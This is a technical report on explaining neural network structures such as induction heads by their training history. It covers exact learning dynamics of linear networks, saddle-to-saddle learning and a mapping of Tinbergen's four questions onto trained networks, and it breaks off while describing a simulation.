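# Explaining Neural Network Structure by Its Training History: Exact Learning Dynamics, Saddle-to-Saddle Learning and Circuits

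## Networks, training and the structures to be explained

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function and a training procedure, which then adjusts the weights using example data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, points out that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. A trained network therefore contains structure that nobody designed.

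There are two ways to explain such a structure. A circuit account describes what it does in the finished network, while a learning-history explanation, of a kind philosophers call etiological, derives it from the training process that produced it. Nobody can yet derive the whole training history of a large language model, but the histories of some simplified networks can be derived exactly, and the theory starts with those networks.

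### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network processes vectors (lists of numbers) in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a vector of adjustable biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to every entry of the result. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form xₗ = φ(Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where xₗ is the output of layer l and the input to the next layer.

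If φ leaves its argument unchanged and there are no biases, the result is a deep linear network. With two weight matrices it computes y = W₂W₁x. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. But it changes how the network learns, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, so the linear network is useful as a model of training.

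The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For the linear network it is usually the squared error, the sum over all training examples of ‖y − W₂W₁x‖². A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss L would rise if each weight increased a little, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the opposite way:

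θ ← θ − λ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and the learning rate λ sets the step size. As λ shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a continuous path called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists prefer gradient flow because they can sometimes solve this equation. But real training takes steps of finite size and usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the solution leaves out any effects of step size or of noise in the gradient estimate.

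### Singular modes and rank

What a linear network learns depends on how inputs and desired outputs go together in the data. Take three training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and desired outputs (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each desired output by its input and adding up the results gives the input-output correlation matrix, which stands on the left below. The singular value decomposition splits it into three simple pieces:

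```
[ 3  1  0 ]         [ ½  ½  0 ]         [  ½ -½  0 ]         [ 0  0  0 ]
[ 1  3  0 ]  =  4 × [ ½  ½  0 ]  +  2 × [ -½  ½  0 ]  +  1 × [ 0  0  0 ]
[ 0  0  1 ]         [ 0  0  0 ]         [  0  0  0 ]         [ 0  0  1 ]
```

Each piece, called a singular mode, pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength s, its singular value. The mode of strength 4 pairs the input direction (1, 1, 0) with the output direction (1, 1, 0) and represents what the first two examples have in common. The mode of strength 2 pairs (1, −1, 0) with (1, −1, 0) and represents what distinguishes them. The mode of strength 1 involves only the third example. Every matrix can be decomposed this way, with the input directions at right angles to one another and the output directions too. Saxe and colleagues note that when the inputs are also at right angles and of unit length, as they are here,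 the correlation matrix contains everything about the data that training a linear network uses.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its modes with a strength above zero, which is also the number of independent directions it uses. The matrix above has rank 3. With only its strongest mode, it would have rank 1 and would give the first two examples the same output, (2, 2, 0), and the third an output of zero. Adding the mode of strength 2 raises the rank to 2 and gives the first two examples their correct, different outputs.

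Rank also limits what a small network can represent, because the rank of W₂W₁ cannot exceed the number of units in the layer between the two matrices. With two such units, a network that has finished training on this data would compute the modes of strength 4 and 2 and miss the third. By Saxe and colleagues' analysis, the only stable end state keeps the strongest modes, up to the number the rank allows. During training, the mode strength u measures how much of a mode the network has learned so far, from near 0 up to s. The exact solution gives u at every moment, and u rises sooner for stronger modes.

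### Saddles and plateaus

The smallest linear network with two layers has a single weight in each, a and b. If it should turn the input 1 into the output 1, half the squared error is

L(a, b) = (1 − ab)² / 2

The gradient has two entries, −b(1 − ab) and −a(1 − ab). Both are zero at a = b = 0, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, although the loss is 1/2 and could be 0. If both weights shift to the same small value ε, the loss becomes (1 − ε²)²/2, slightly below 1/2. If they shift in opposite directions, to ε and −ε, the loss becomes (1 + ε²)²/2, slightly above 1/2. A point like this, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, is a saddle.

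Weights that start near a saddle leave it slowly, because the gradient there is tiny. From a = b = 0.01, gradient flow takes about 3.5 units of time to bring the product ab up to 0.1, and during this plateau the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.41. It then takes 2.2 units to bring ab from 0.1 to 0.9, and the loss drops to 0.005. Starting ten times closer to the saddle, at a = b = 0.001, lengthens the plateau by about 2.3 units but doesn't change the duration of the fast drop. The length of the plateau thus grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the starting value of a and b.

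A sudden drop in the loss therefore does not need a sudden cause, since neither the data nor the training procedure changes when this small network starts to improve. Saddles also occur beyond this example. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues study, every point with zero gradient is either a best solution or a saddle. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified model of attention, the component that the next part describes. With small initial weights, training in that model stays near one saddle for a time that again grows as log(1/ε), then leaves abruptly in a new direction.

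### Attention heads and circuits

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token of the text, and its layers add information to these vectors. An attention head is the component that moves information from one position to another. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head "attends" to a position when that position's weight is large. Finally, it takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Queries and keys thus determine where the information comes from, and values determine what it is.

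Two heads in different layers can together continue a repeated pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the likely next word is "sat". The computation has two steps (taking each word as one token):

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from every position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "sat" now also carries the information that the previous token was "cat".
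2. A head in a later layer, at the second "cat", has a query that matches any position whose previous token was "cat". The match is "sat". The head copies "sat" to the current position and so raises its probability as the next token.

The head in the second step is the induction head, though *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for the pair. The paper explains that one layer is not enough because the vectors at "sat" and at the second "cat" have no information in common at the start, so a query has nothing to match.

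Neither step depends on which words are involved, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases cannot help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. Researchers often express the first condition as a score. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) averages the attention from each token in the repeated half to the token that followed its first occurrence, and counts a head as an induction head if the average is above 0.3. This cut-off is a convention, and the training step at which induction heads "appear" can depend on it.

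The two heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that many researchers also require the components to perform almost as well as the full model on some narrow task. It notes that induction heads are only part of the path from input to output. On the input "ABABA", a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognizes a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it arrives at "B" after attending to the right place.

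Researchers study what a component contributes by ablating it, which means removing or disabling it, and seeing how the model's behavior changes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the induction heads that copy single tokens, and models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is good evidence about what those heads do in the finished model, but it doesn't show how they formed during training.

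That requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular points in training. Pythia, a family of openly released language models, has 154 per model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looks for circuits at all 154, which it lists as steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so neighboring late checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, and they would not show a structure that formed and vanished between them.

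### In-context and in-weights learning

In-context learning (ICL) means solving a task from examples given in the input, without changing the model's weights. Given "dax: red, wug: blue, dax:", a model that answers "red" must have used the prompt, because "dax" is an invented word that has no color anywhere else. In-weights learning (IWL) means solving a task from associations that training stored in the weights. A model uses IWL when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", because the prompt does not contain the answer.

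In-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) often both give the right answer, so ordinary accuracy does not show which one a model used. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) therefore tests ICL on inputs with freshly drawn random classes, whose answers cannot be stored in the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) follows ICL and IWL through training with a separate test for each.

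Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" more broadly, to mean that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones. They measure it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. That measure includes every benefit of a longer context, even those unrelated to learning a task from examples, so evidence about it does not necessarily apply to the narrower ability.

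### What a learning-history explanation has to deliver

The task is to explain why a structure in a trained network formed, and why it formed when it did. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most work on circuits describes what a model computes but never addresses the question "why did the model develop this behavior?" Their paper is an argument about research priorities, but the reason it gives for asking is practical. An account of the training process can apply to every model the process produces, not only to one set of weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction by comparing the study of circuits to biology and the mathematics of learning to physics.

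The induction head illustrates the difference. Muşat and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer on lists of N items, each followed by its label. One of the items then appears again, and the model has to give its label. Three numbers describe the resulting circuit. The first, α, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The second, β, sets how strongly the repeated item attends to the label that carries a matching item. The third, γ, sets how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved. This circuit account is a nearly complete description of how the trained model solves the task.

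Muşat and colleagues prove that γ emerges first, then β, then α, the reverse of their order in the computation. Before any attention has formed, the heads return a plain average over the context. This average includes the correct label with a weight of roughly 1/N, so outputting it gives a lower loss than outputting nothing, and γ grows. Once γ is in place, attending to the right label lowers the loss. Untrained attention already mixes a small amount of each item into its label, which is enough for β to start growing. With β and γ both present, sharper attention in the first layer immediately lowers the loss, and α rises quickly. The waiting time for the whole circuit grows with the square of N, so doubling the number of pairs in a long list roughly quadruples the wait.

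This explanation covers both halves of the task, but only for an idealized case. The proof assumes gradient flow from weights of exactly zero, orthogonal input vectors, a question that always concerns the last pair, and a model in which only α, β and γ can change. The last assumption has some experimental support, since training with all the other parameters held at zero gave very similar curves. Only real training runs can settle whether the order holds in an ordinary language model.

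To give or judge such an explanation, one first settles exactly which "why" question is being asked. One then solves a simple model, checks the conditions under which it learns in stages, and describes how rank grows as training passes from saddle to saddle. The next step is to find out how much of this carries over to nonlinear networks and to attention. One then compares the predicted order with checkpoints from real image and language models, and uses training interventions (deliberate changes to the training process) to test whether a circuit caused the drop in loss that accompanied it. The last steps are to check whether the circuit is still there when training ends and to ask what its history adds to a description of the finished network.

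## Deciding which "why" question is being asked

The question "Why does this network contain an induction head?" has several correct answers. The head lowers the loss by copying text that repeats. A particular series of weight changes during training produced it. Engineers also chose an architecture in which such a head can form. Each answer needs its own kind of evidence, and readers can easily mistake support for one as support for another. Biologists had the same difficulty explaining animal behavior, and some AI researchers have borrowed their way of handling it.

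### Two divisions from biology

*Cause and Effect in Biology* (Mayr, 1961) distinguishes functional biologists, who ask "How?", from evolutionary biologists, who ask "Why?". A functional biologist isolates a part of an organism, such as a joint or a DNA molecule, and experiments on it until it is clear how the part works. An evolutionary biologist looks for the causes of an organism's characteristics in the history of its species. Mayr warns that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and says that the evolutionist means the historical "how come?".

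Mayr's example is a warbler that began its migration from New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He lists four equally legitimate causes. One is that the bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Another is that its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals from the environment. Neither describes what happened in the bird's body that night. That requires what Mayr called a proximate cause, an immediate, mechanical influence on a trait. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of day length, which affects the concentration of a hormone in a bird's brain. Ultimate causes, in the paper's summary of Mayr, are historical and explain why an organism has one trait rather than another, often by natural selection. Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing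 that one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones.

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the matter more finely in 1963, in "On aims and methods of Ethology". As Taborsky, in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, relates, Tinbergen took over three problems from Julian Huxley (causation, survival value and evolution) and added the development of the individual. Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, illustrates the resulting four questions with fever:

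- Mechanism: how does the body detect the relevant cues and raise its temperature?
- Development: how do these mechanisms form in an individual?
- Function: what selective advantage does the capacity for fever give?
- Evolutionary history: how did the mechanisms evolve?

Nesse counts mechanism and development as proximate questions, and function and evolutionary history as evolutionary ones. Mayr himself later recommended "evolutionary" in place of "ultimate", which Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland have criticized as ambiguous. Nesse's grouping shows the ambiguity, since one label covers both what a trait is good for and how it evolved.

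The word "function" also causes confusion. Mayr's functional biologists study how a part works, which is mechanism in Tinbergen's scheme. Interpretability researchers often use "function" in Mayr's sense, so that "the function of this head" means the computation it performs. This report uses the word in Tinbergen's sense.

Tinbergen called his classification of four questions "pragmatic rather than logical" and did not claim that the questions were fully separate. Taborsky points out that survival value is one of the things that drive evolution, so the two are hardly alternatives, and that nobody can understand how a behavior develops without considering both its mechanism and its survival value. Because the questions overlap in these ways, the list is safer to use as a set of reminders than as a theory of explanation.

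### The four questions for trained networks

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the four questions to AI systems, following an earlier adaptation by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues. Mechanism concerns what inside the machine causes its behavior, and the paper notes that this is already the standard subject of research on circuits. Development covers training data, architecture, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and how behaviors change over the machine's "lifetime". Function covers a machine's purpose or consequences. Evolution covers the incentives, including market forces, that shaped the dominant kinds of model.

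This version is about whole machines and needs some adjustment for a structure inside one. We know a machine's purpose because its builders wrote down its training objective, whereas a biologist has to infer what a brain region is for. But knowing the objective is not enough to determine what any particular part contributes. He and colleagues recount experiments that tested image classifiers on pictures with mismatched shapes and textures, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant. The networks relied more on texture than on shape. Their builders had wanted object recognition, and texture detectors lowered the loss on the training images.

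Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs (2023) use neural networks to ask "why" questions about brains. If a network optimized for a task that people also perform ends up with a property that human brains have, the demands of the task may explain the property. Of Tinbergen's four questions, this answers the one about function. It doesn't explain how the property develops in people, because a network in training and a growing child could reach the same good solution by quite different routes.

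### Four answers for one induction head

Suppose a language model correctly completes an unusual name when it reappears in a text, and researchers have traced this behavior to an induction head.

The mechanism is the two-step computation described earlier. Researchers can establish it by measuring attention and ablating heads in the trained model, without using earlier checkpoints.

The best available developmental answer is the derivation by Muşat and colleagues, which explains the order in which the parts of the circuit form and how long the whole circuit takes to form. It partly answers a question raised earlier by He and colleagues, who noted that Olsson and colleagues attribute most in-context learning to induction heads but do not address why the heads accumulate during training, for instance whether the architecture or the hyperparameters are responsible. The derivation covers only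 a simplified model on one artificial task. A developmental answer for the language model in the unusual-name example would also have to explain which regularities in its training text favored the head, and whether different random starting weights would have changed the outcome.

The function of the head is to make the next token easier to predict when a sequence repeats. This involves at least two separate facts, that the head lowered the training loss while it was forming and that it improves predictions now. The ablations by Feucht and colleagues are evidence for the second, because models paraphrased what they would otherwise have copied. A head could have been useful at step 5,000 but nearly redundant by the end of training because other components had taken over the copying, so we need to state which point in training a claim about function refers to.

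Evolutionary history concerns what the model started with. An induction head of this kind needs at least two attention layers, and the engineers adopted an existing design that stacks many. They did not choose it to produce induction heads, which nobody had described when the transformer became popular. The answer is different for a fine-tuned model, which is an already trained model that someone has trained further on other data. It may already have had its induction head when fine-tuning began, in which case studying the fine-tuning will not reveal how the head formed.

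### Whether training is development or selection

On Nesse's arrangement, a learning-history explanation is proximate because it describes how one network, starting with an architecture and random weights, gradually acquires its abilities, much as an individual animal does. Mayr would probably have said that a network has no ultimate causes at all. In a recording published by Web of Stories, he says that inanimate matter has only one set of causes, while living organisms always have both proximate and ultimate ones. Organisms have ultimate causes because they have a genetic program shaped by their ancestors' survival, and a network trained from random weights has no equivalent.

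There are also good reasons to call the explanation ultimate. Ultimate causes explain why an organism has one trait rather than another, and training explains why a network has an induction head rather than some other structure or none. The head grew because it lowered the loss, so training explains the head by its effects, just as natural selection explains a trait by its effects on reproduction. Naomi Saphra, co-author of *Mechanistic?*, draws this comparison in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine. She adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing evolution with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches). She says most of her colleagues try to work out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way.

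Biologists also disagree about whether learning is always proximate. Laland and colleagues describe a dispute about human cooperation. One camp treats the cultural transmission of behavior as proximate and accuses the other of confusing "how" with "why". The other camp replies that teaching, imitation and punishment change which behaviors selection favors, and so belong in the evolutionary explanation. Many researchers who study culture also see processes other than natural selection as the ultimate source of a trait's design. If social learning over generations can count as an ultimate cause, gradient descent may count as one too.

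But the comparison with natural selection breaks down at two points, and both matter for the theory of training.

Natural selection acts on a population of variants that differ in how well they reproduce and pass those differences to their offspring. Gradient descent has a single set of weights, which it overwrites at every step, so nothing competes or reproduces. Researchers can train many networks from different random starting weights, and Saphra recommends using the variation between runs as evidence. If a structure and a behavior go together across many runs, with everything else controlled for, they are probably linked. These runs form a population in the statistical sense, but they don't compete or inherit anything from one another.

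The second difference is that mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection then sorts them, whereas gradient descent calculates which direction of change in all the weights lowers the loss. In the two-weight network from the previous section, for example, with loss (1 − ab)²/2, gradient descent that starts exactly at the saddle, a = b = 0, never leaves it. Random batches make no difference, because the gradient there is zero for every training example. A population of identical networks at the same point would leave the saddle in one generation if each offspring changed both weights by small, independent random amounts and only the offspring with the lowest loss survived. In about half of the offspring, the two changes would have the same sign, which makes ab positive and the loss smaller than 1/2.

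Near the saddle, the two processes also differ in what determines their speed. Under gradient flow, smaller starting weights lead to a longer plateau. For the population, the speed depends on the size of the mutations, and the starting weights hardly matter once they are smaller than the mutations. Predictions about plateaus and the order of learning therefore depend on gradient descent in particular, and do not follow from the general idea that training "selects" useful structures.

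Training resembles the evolution of the peacock's tail more than the migration of Mayr's warbler, because it involves feedback. The tail evolves under the mating preferences of peahens, and those preferences evolve along with the tail, whereas a warbler's migration has no effect on the seasons. Laland and colleagues use the peacock's tail to argue against a strict division between proximate and ultimate causes. In the derivation by Muşat and colleagues, growth in the output strength changes what lowers the loss and so creates the pressure that sharpens attention, even though the data and the objective stay the same.

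On balance, the proximate reading fits better. A learning-history explanation answers the question about development, but it also refers to function because it describes each change as lowering the loss. Taborsky's objection to Tinbergen's scheme leads one to expect this mixture. However, each reference to function covers only a small change in one network at one moment of training. People who say that training "selected" a structure may assume that the structure is the best available or that the finished network still needs it, but the derivation supports neither assumption.

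### What could count as evolutionary history

If training corresponds to development, evolutionary history must correspond to what a model inherits from earlier models, which can be a design or actual weights. Two of Mayr's examples illustrate the difference. A young cowbird is raised by another species but seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, without ever having seen one, because it inherits a specific pattern. A gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire a pattern, and accepts the first moving object it can follow as its parent. A transformer trained from random weights resembles the gosling, because its architecture makes induction heads possible but training has to produce them. A fine-tuned model can resemble the cowbird and have the heads from the start.

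Architectures come closer to forming a population than training runs do, because many groups build models, copy designs that worked and drop others. But people propose the variations with a purpose in mind, and commercial incentives affect which of them spread. This looks more like the cultural evolution that Laland and colleagues describe, in which designs emerge from a long series of refinements to existing technology. Weights are also inherited differently from genes. A fine-tuned model inherits what its predecessor acquired in training, whereas Mayr calls it unthinkable that characteristics acquired in life could pass into the DNA of the germ cells.

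Shared ancestry limits what a comparison between models can prove. Tinbergen recommended comparative methods to find out whether a similarity between species is due to common descent or convergent evolution. The same question arises when two language models contain induction heads. If they were trained separately from random weights, the similarity suggests that this kind of training tends to produce such heads. If both are fine-tuned versions of one base model, they count as a single observation. Even separately trained models are not fully independent if they share an architecture and much of their training text.

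### Checking which question a claim answers

Most published claims do not announce which question they address. A workable test is to complete the claim with "rather than", and then ask what one would have to change to find out whether it is true. For the induction head, the completed claims look like this:

| Question | Completed claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The model repeats the name rather than producing another word because this head copies it. | Ablation and other experiments on the finished network |
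| Development | The head formed at this stage rather than earlier, later or never because of how the weights changed. | Checkpoints, a derivation with stated assumptions, training interventions |
| Function | The head grew, or remains, rather than fading because it lowers the loss on repeated text. | The loss with and without the head, at the time the claim is about |
| Evolutionary history | The model could form the head, or had it from the start, rather than lacking it because of what it took over from earlier models. | Comparisons between architectures, the weights of the base model |

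"Induction heads explain in-context learning" is a claim about mechanism, because ablating the heads in a trained model would test it. "In-context learning appears when induction heads form" is a claim about development, but it explains only the ability, not why the heads form.

The usual error is to answer one of these questions with evidence for another, and it is easiest to make with ablation. If removing a head from a trained model makes it worse at copying, the head matters for copying in that model, but this doesn't show that training produced the head because it was needed for copying. The head may have formed for another reason and only later been used for copying, or the model might have learned to copy just as well without it. In the Quanta interview, Saphra mentions image classifiers that performed better when researchers prevented a conspicuous type of neuron from forming.

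The opposite mistake is to infer what a structure does now from the reason it formed. An explanation of why it formed can be correct even if the finished network works without that structure.

Arguments that infer a mechanism from its function fail for a different reason. He et al. point out that different mechanisms can perform in-context learning, so the usefulness of an induction head for a task is weak evidence that a given model uses one. It is even weaker evidence about training, because a circuit that solves the task perfectly might form so slowly that the model learns another solution first.

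## Solving a two-layer linear network exactly

For a linear network with two weight matrices, one can calculate in advance when training will produce each part of the final input-output map. Saxe and colleagues published the solution in 2013. They started from the gradient flow equations, made some assumptions about the data and the initial weights, and changed coordinates to split one large problem into many small ones.

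### From weights to modes

The network computes W₂W₁x, and we take half the summed squared error as its loss. For a small learning rate λ, gradient descent then follows two equations:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁K)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁K)W₁ᵀ

C is the input-output correlation matrix, and K is the input correlation matrix, the sum of xxᵀ over the training examples. The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. t is the number of passes through the training data, and τ equals 1/λ, so with λ = 0.01, τ is 100 passes.

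The bracket contains the part of the task that the network still gets wrong. Each equation multiplies it by the other weight matrix, so neither matrix can grow quickly while the other is small. This also makes the equations nonlinear, although the network is linear.

Saxe and colleagues next assume that K is the identity matrix. This holds for the three inputs in the earlier example and for whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The bracket then becomes C − W₂W₁, the difference between the matrix to be learned and the matrix the network currently computes.

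The singular value decomposition gives C = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and S has the strengths on its diagonal. We can now describe the weights by how they connect to modes rather than to single inputs and outputs. Let aᵢ be the list of weights that lead from the input direction of mode i to the hidden units (the units between the two matrices), and let bᵢ be the list of weights that lead from the hidden units to the output direction of mode i. The equation for aᵢ is

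τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other modes j. The equation for bᵢ is the same with a and b exchanged.

The dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is the strength u of mode i. While u is below sᵢ, the first term moves aᵢ towards bᵢ, and the matching term in the other equation moves bᵢ towards aᵢ. Both lists therefore grow longer and come to point the same way.

The second term describes competition. The product aᵢ·bⱼ measures how much of input direction i leaks into output direction j. In the earlier example, if the mode of strength 4 leaked into the mode of strength 2, what the first two examples have in common would produce an output that distinguishes them. Any leakage increases the loss, so training pushes aᵢ and bⱼ towards right angles.

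### Separating the modes

Competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start, so Saxe and colleagues choose a special one. They give each mode its own direction in the space of hidden units, at right angles to the others, and let aᵢ and bᵢ both point along it. Every leakage term then starts at zero and stays there, so the modes remain separate throughout training. These weight settings form an invariant manifold, a set that training never leaves if it starts exactly on the set.

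Constructing this starting point requires the singular value decomposition of the task, so one must already know the directions the network is supposed to learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls it "task-aligned" for this reason. Ordinary training starts from random weights. The argument for using the solution anyway is that competition drives a network with small random weights towards the decoupled arrangement, and one can check in simulations whether it gets there soon enough.

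Within a decoupled mode only two numbers remain, the lengths a and b of the two lists:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

With s = 1 and τ = 1, this is the two-weight network used earlier to illustrate saddles. A decoupled network of any width therefore behaves like a collection of independent two-weight networks, one for each mode.

There is a useful shortcut. Multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b. The right-hand sides are now equal, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and a² − b² never changes. Suppose a starts at 0.02 and b at 0.01. Then a² − b² is 0.0003 throughout training, and by the time ab reaches 1 the two numbers differ by less than 0.0002. Small starting weights therefore become nearly equal, which justifies setting a = b. (Large or badly unbalanced starting weights can lead to quite different learning.)

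By the product rule, u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. With a = b, both squares equal u, and so

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u keeps growth slow at the start, and the factor s − u brings it to a halt at s. In between, u follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The time it takes to get from a starting strength u₀ to a later strength u_f is

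t = (τ/2s) ln[ u_f(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u_f)) ]

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, which is proportional to the mode's strength, s. If several modes start equally small, the one with the largest s therefore grows fastest and is the first to become large enough to affect the loss.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) lists three conditions for using this solution: learning must be gradual, the two layers must start roughly balanced, and the modes must start roughly decoupled. Small random weights approximately satisfy the last two. The first limits the learning rate λ, because even the fastest mode must take many passes through the data to learn. A mode takes a time of order τ/s, so in the example, where the largest s is 4, λ must be well below 1/4.

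### The example with strengths 4, 2 and 1

The three training examples used earlier have modes of strength 4, 2 and 1. Suppose all three modes start from the same u₀. The formula gives the half-learning time, when u reaches s/2, as (τ/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. The table also shows how long each mode takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength.

| Strength s | Half-learning time, u₀ = 0.001 | Half-learning time, u₀ = 0.000001 | Rise from 10% to 90%, either u₀ |
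|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04τ | 1.90τ | 0.55τ |
| 2 | 1.90τ | 3.63τ | 1.10τ |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 6.91τ | 2.20τ |

The length of the rise, (τ/2s) ln 81, does not depend on u₀, so smaller initial weights lengthen only the plateaus, as in the two-weight network. They delay weaker modes more, so the gaps between successive half-learning times grow from 0.86τ and 1.55τ to 1.73τ and 3.28τ. Saxe and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that the rise's share of the total learning time approaches zero as the initial weights approach zero.

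The summed squared error is the sum of (s − u)² over the modes, and it starts at 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. Learning the strongest mode reduces it to 5, learning the next reduces it to 1, and learning the last removes the rest. How visibly the error levels off at 5 and 1 depends on the starting weights. With u₀ = 0.000001, the error is 4.9 at 2.5τ and 0.96 at 5τ, and a plot shows clear steps. With u₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 2 is already growing before the mode of strength 4 has finished, and the error passes 5 at about 1.2τ without leveling off. The network still learns the modes in the same order, so a smooth error curve is poor evidence against learning in order. Checking the order requires measuring the modes themselves.

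The network learns stronger modes first when all modes start from similar strengths, so the order depends on the initial weights as well as on the data. If the mode of strength 4 started at 0.000001 and the mode of strength 2 at 0.001, both would reach half strength at 1.90τ. If the weaker mode started slightly higher, it would get there first. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, also describes a balanced and decoupled start from which the network does not learn its modes in sequence.

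In a network with a single weight matrix, each mode follows the equation τ du/dt = s − u, which Saxe and colleagues derive in the 2018 paper. Every mode that starts from zero reaches half its final strength at 0.69τ, whatever s is. In the example, the summed squared error would therefore fall exponentially, with no plateaus. The one-layer and two-layer networks learn from the same data and can compute the same functions, so the stages and their order result from the data and the two-layer architecture together.

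### What further layers change

The same method works for L weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues again start each mode in its own direction, now in every layer, and give it the same strength in all the matrices. The product of these strengths, u, obeys

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With L = 1 this is the equation for the single matrix, and with L = 2 it is the one solved above. With L = 3 the right-hand side becomes 3u^(4/3)(s − u), which is much smaller near zero, so the waiting time grows with the cube root of 1/u₀ instead of its logarithm.

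For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.000001, that cube root is 100, and a network with three matrices takes about 100τ to reach half strength, compared with about 7τ for a network with two. Once the rise begins, it is about equally fast in both. Going from 10% to 90% takes 2.0τ in the deeper network and 2.2τ in the other. The deeper network takes longer to begin rising even though its individual weights start larger, at 0.01 in each layer compared with 0.001.

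The longer waits also separate the modes more clearly. With three matrices and u₀ = 0.001, the modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half strength at about 2.4τ, 4.7τ and 9.1τ. The error is 4.9 at 3τ, so the step at 5 is visible, whereas two matrices with the same u₀ showed no step. This agrees with an earlier result, cited in *The Accuracy Well* (2026), that deeper linear networks learn modes one after another from starting weights too large for shallower networks to do so.

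Simulations suggest that the order also holds in deeper networks and with noisy gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) trained a linear network of depth six on a task with five modes. Gradient descent learned them from strongest to weakest. With stochastic gradient descent, the network still learned the modes in stages but took longer.

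Saxe and colleagues calculate that the best stable learning rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L. If each network trains at its best rate, the learning time, measured in passes through the data, approaches a finite limit as layers are added. They tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using linear networks of 3 to 100 layers (counting the input and output layers) with decoupled initial weights and u₀ = 0.001. For each depth, they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that learned fastest. Learning times leveled off with depth, as predicted.

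The extra delay at infinite depth is finite, but it is proportional to s/u₀, so it is enormous when the starting strength is tiny. On the same task, learning times kept growing with depth when the initial weights were random Gaussian, but did not depend on depth when they were random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

### Comparing the solution with simulated networks

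In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues tested the two-matrix solution on an artificial task. The network had to predict 1,000 features for each of 32 orthogonal input patterns. They generated the features from a five-level binary tree, so that inputs on neighboring branches had similar features. The network had 32 hidden units and started with u₀ = 0.000001.

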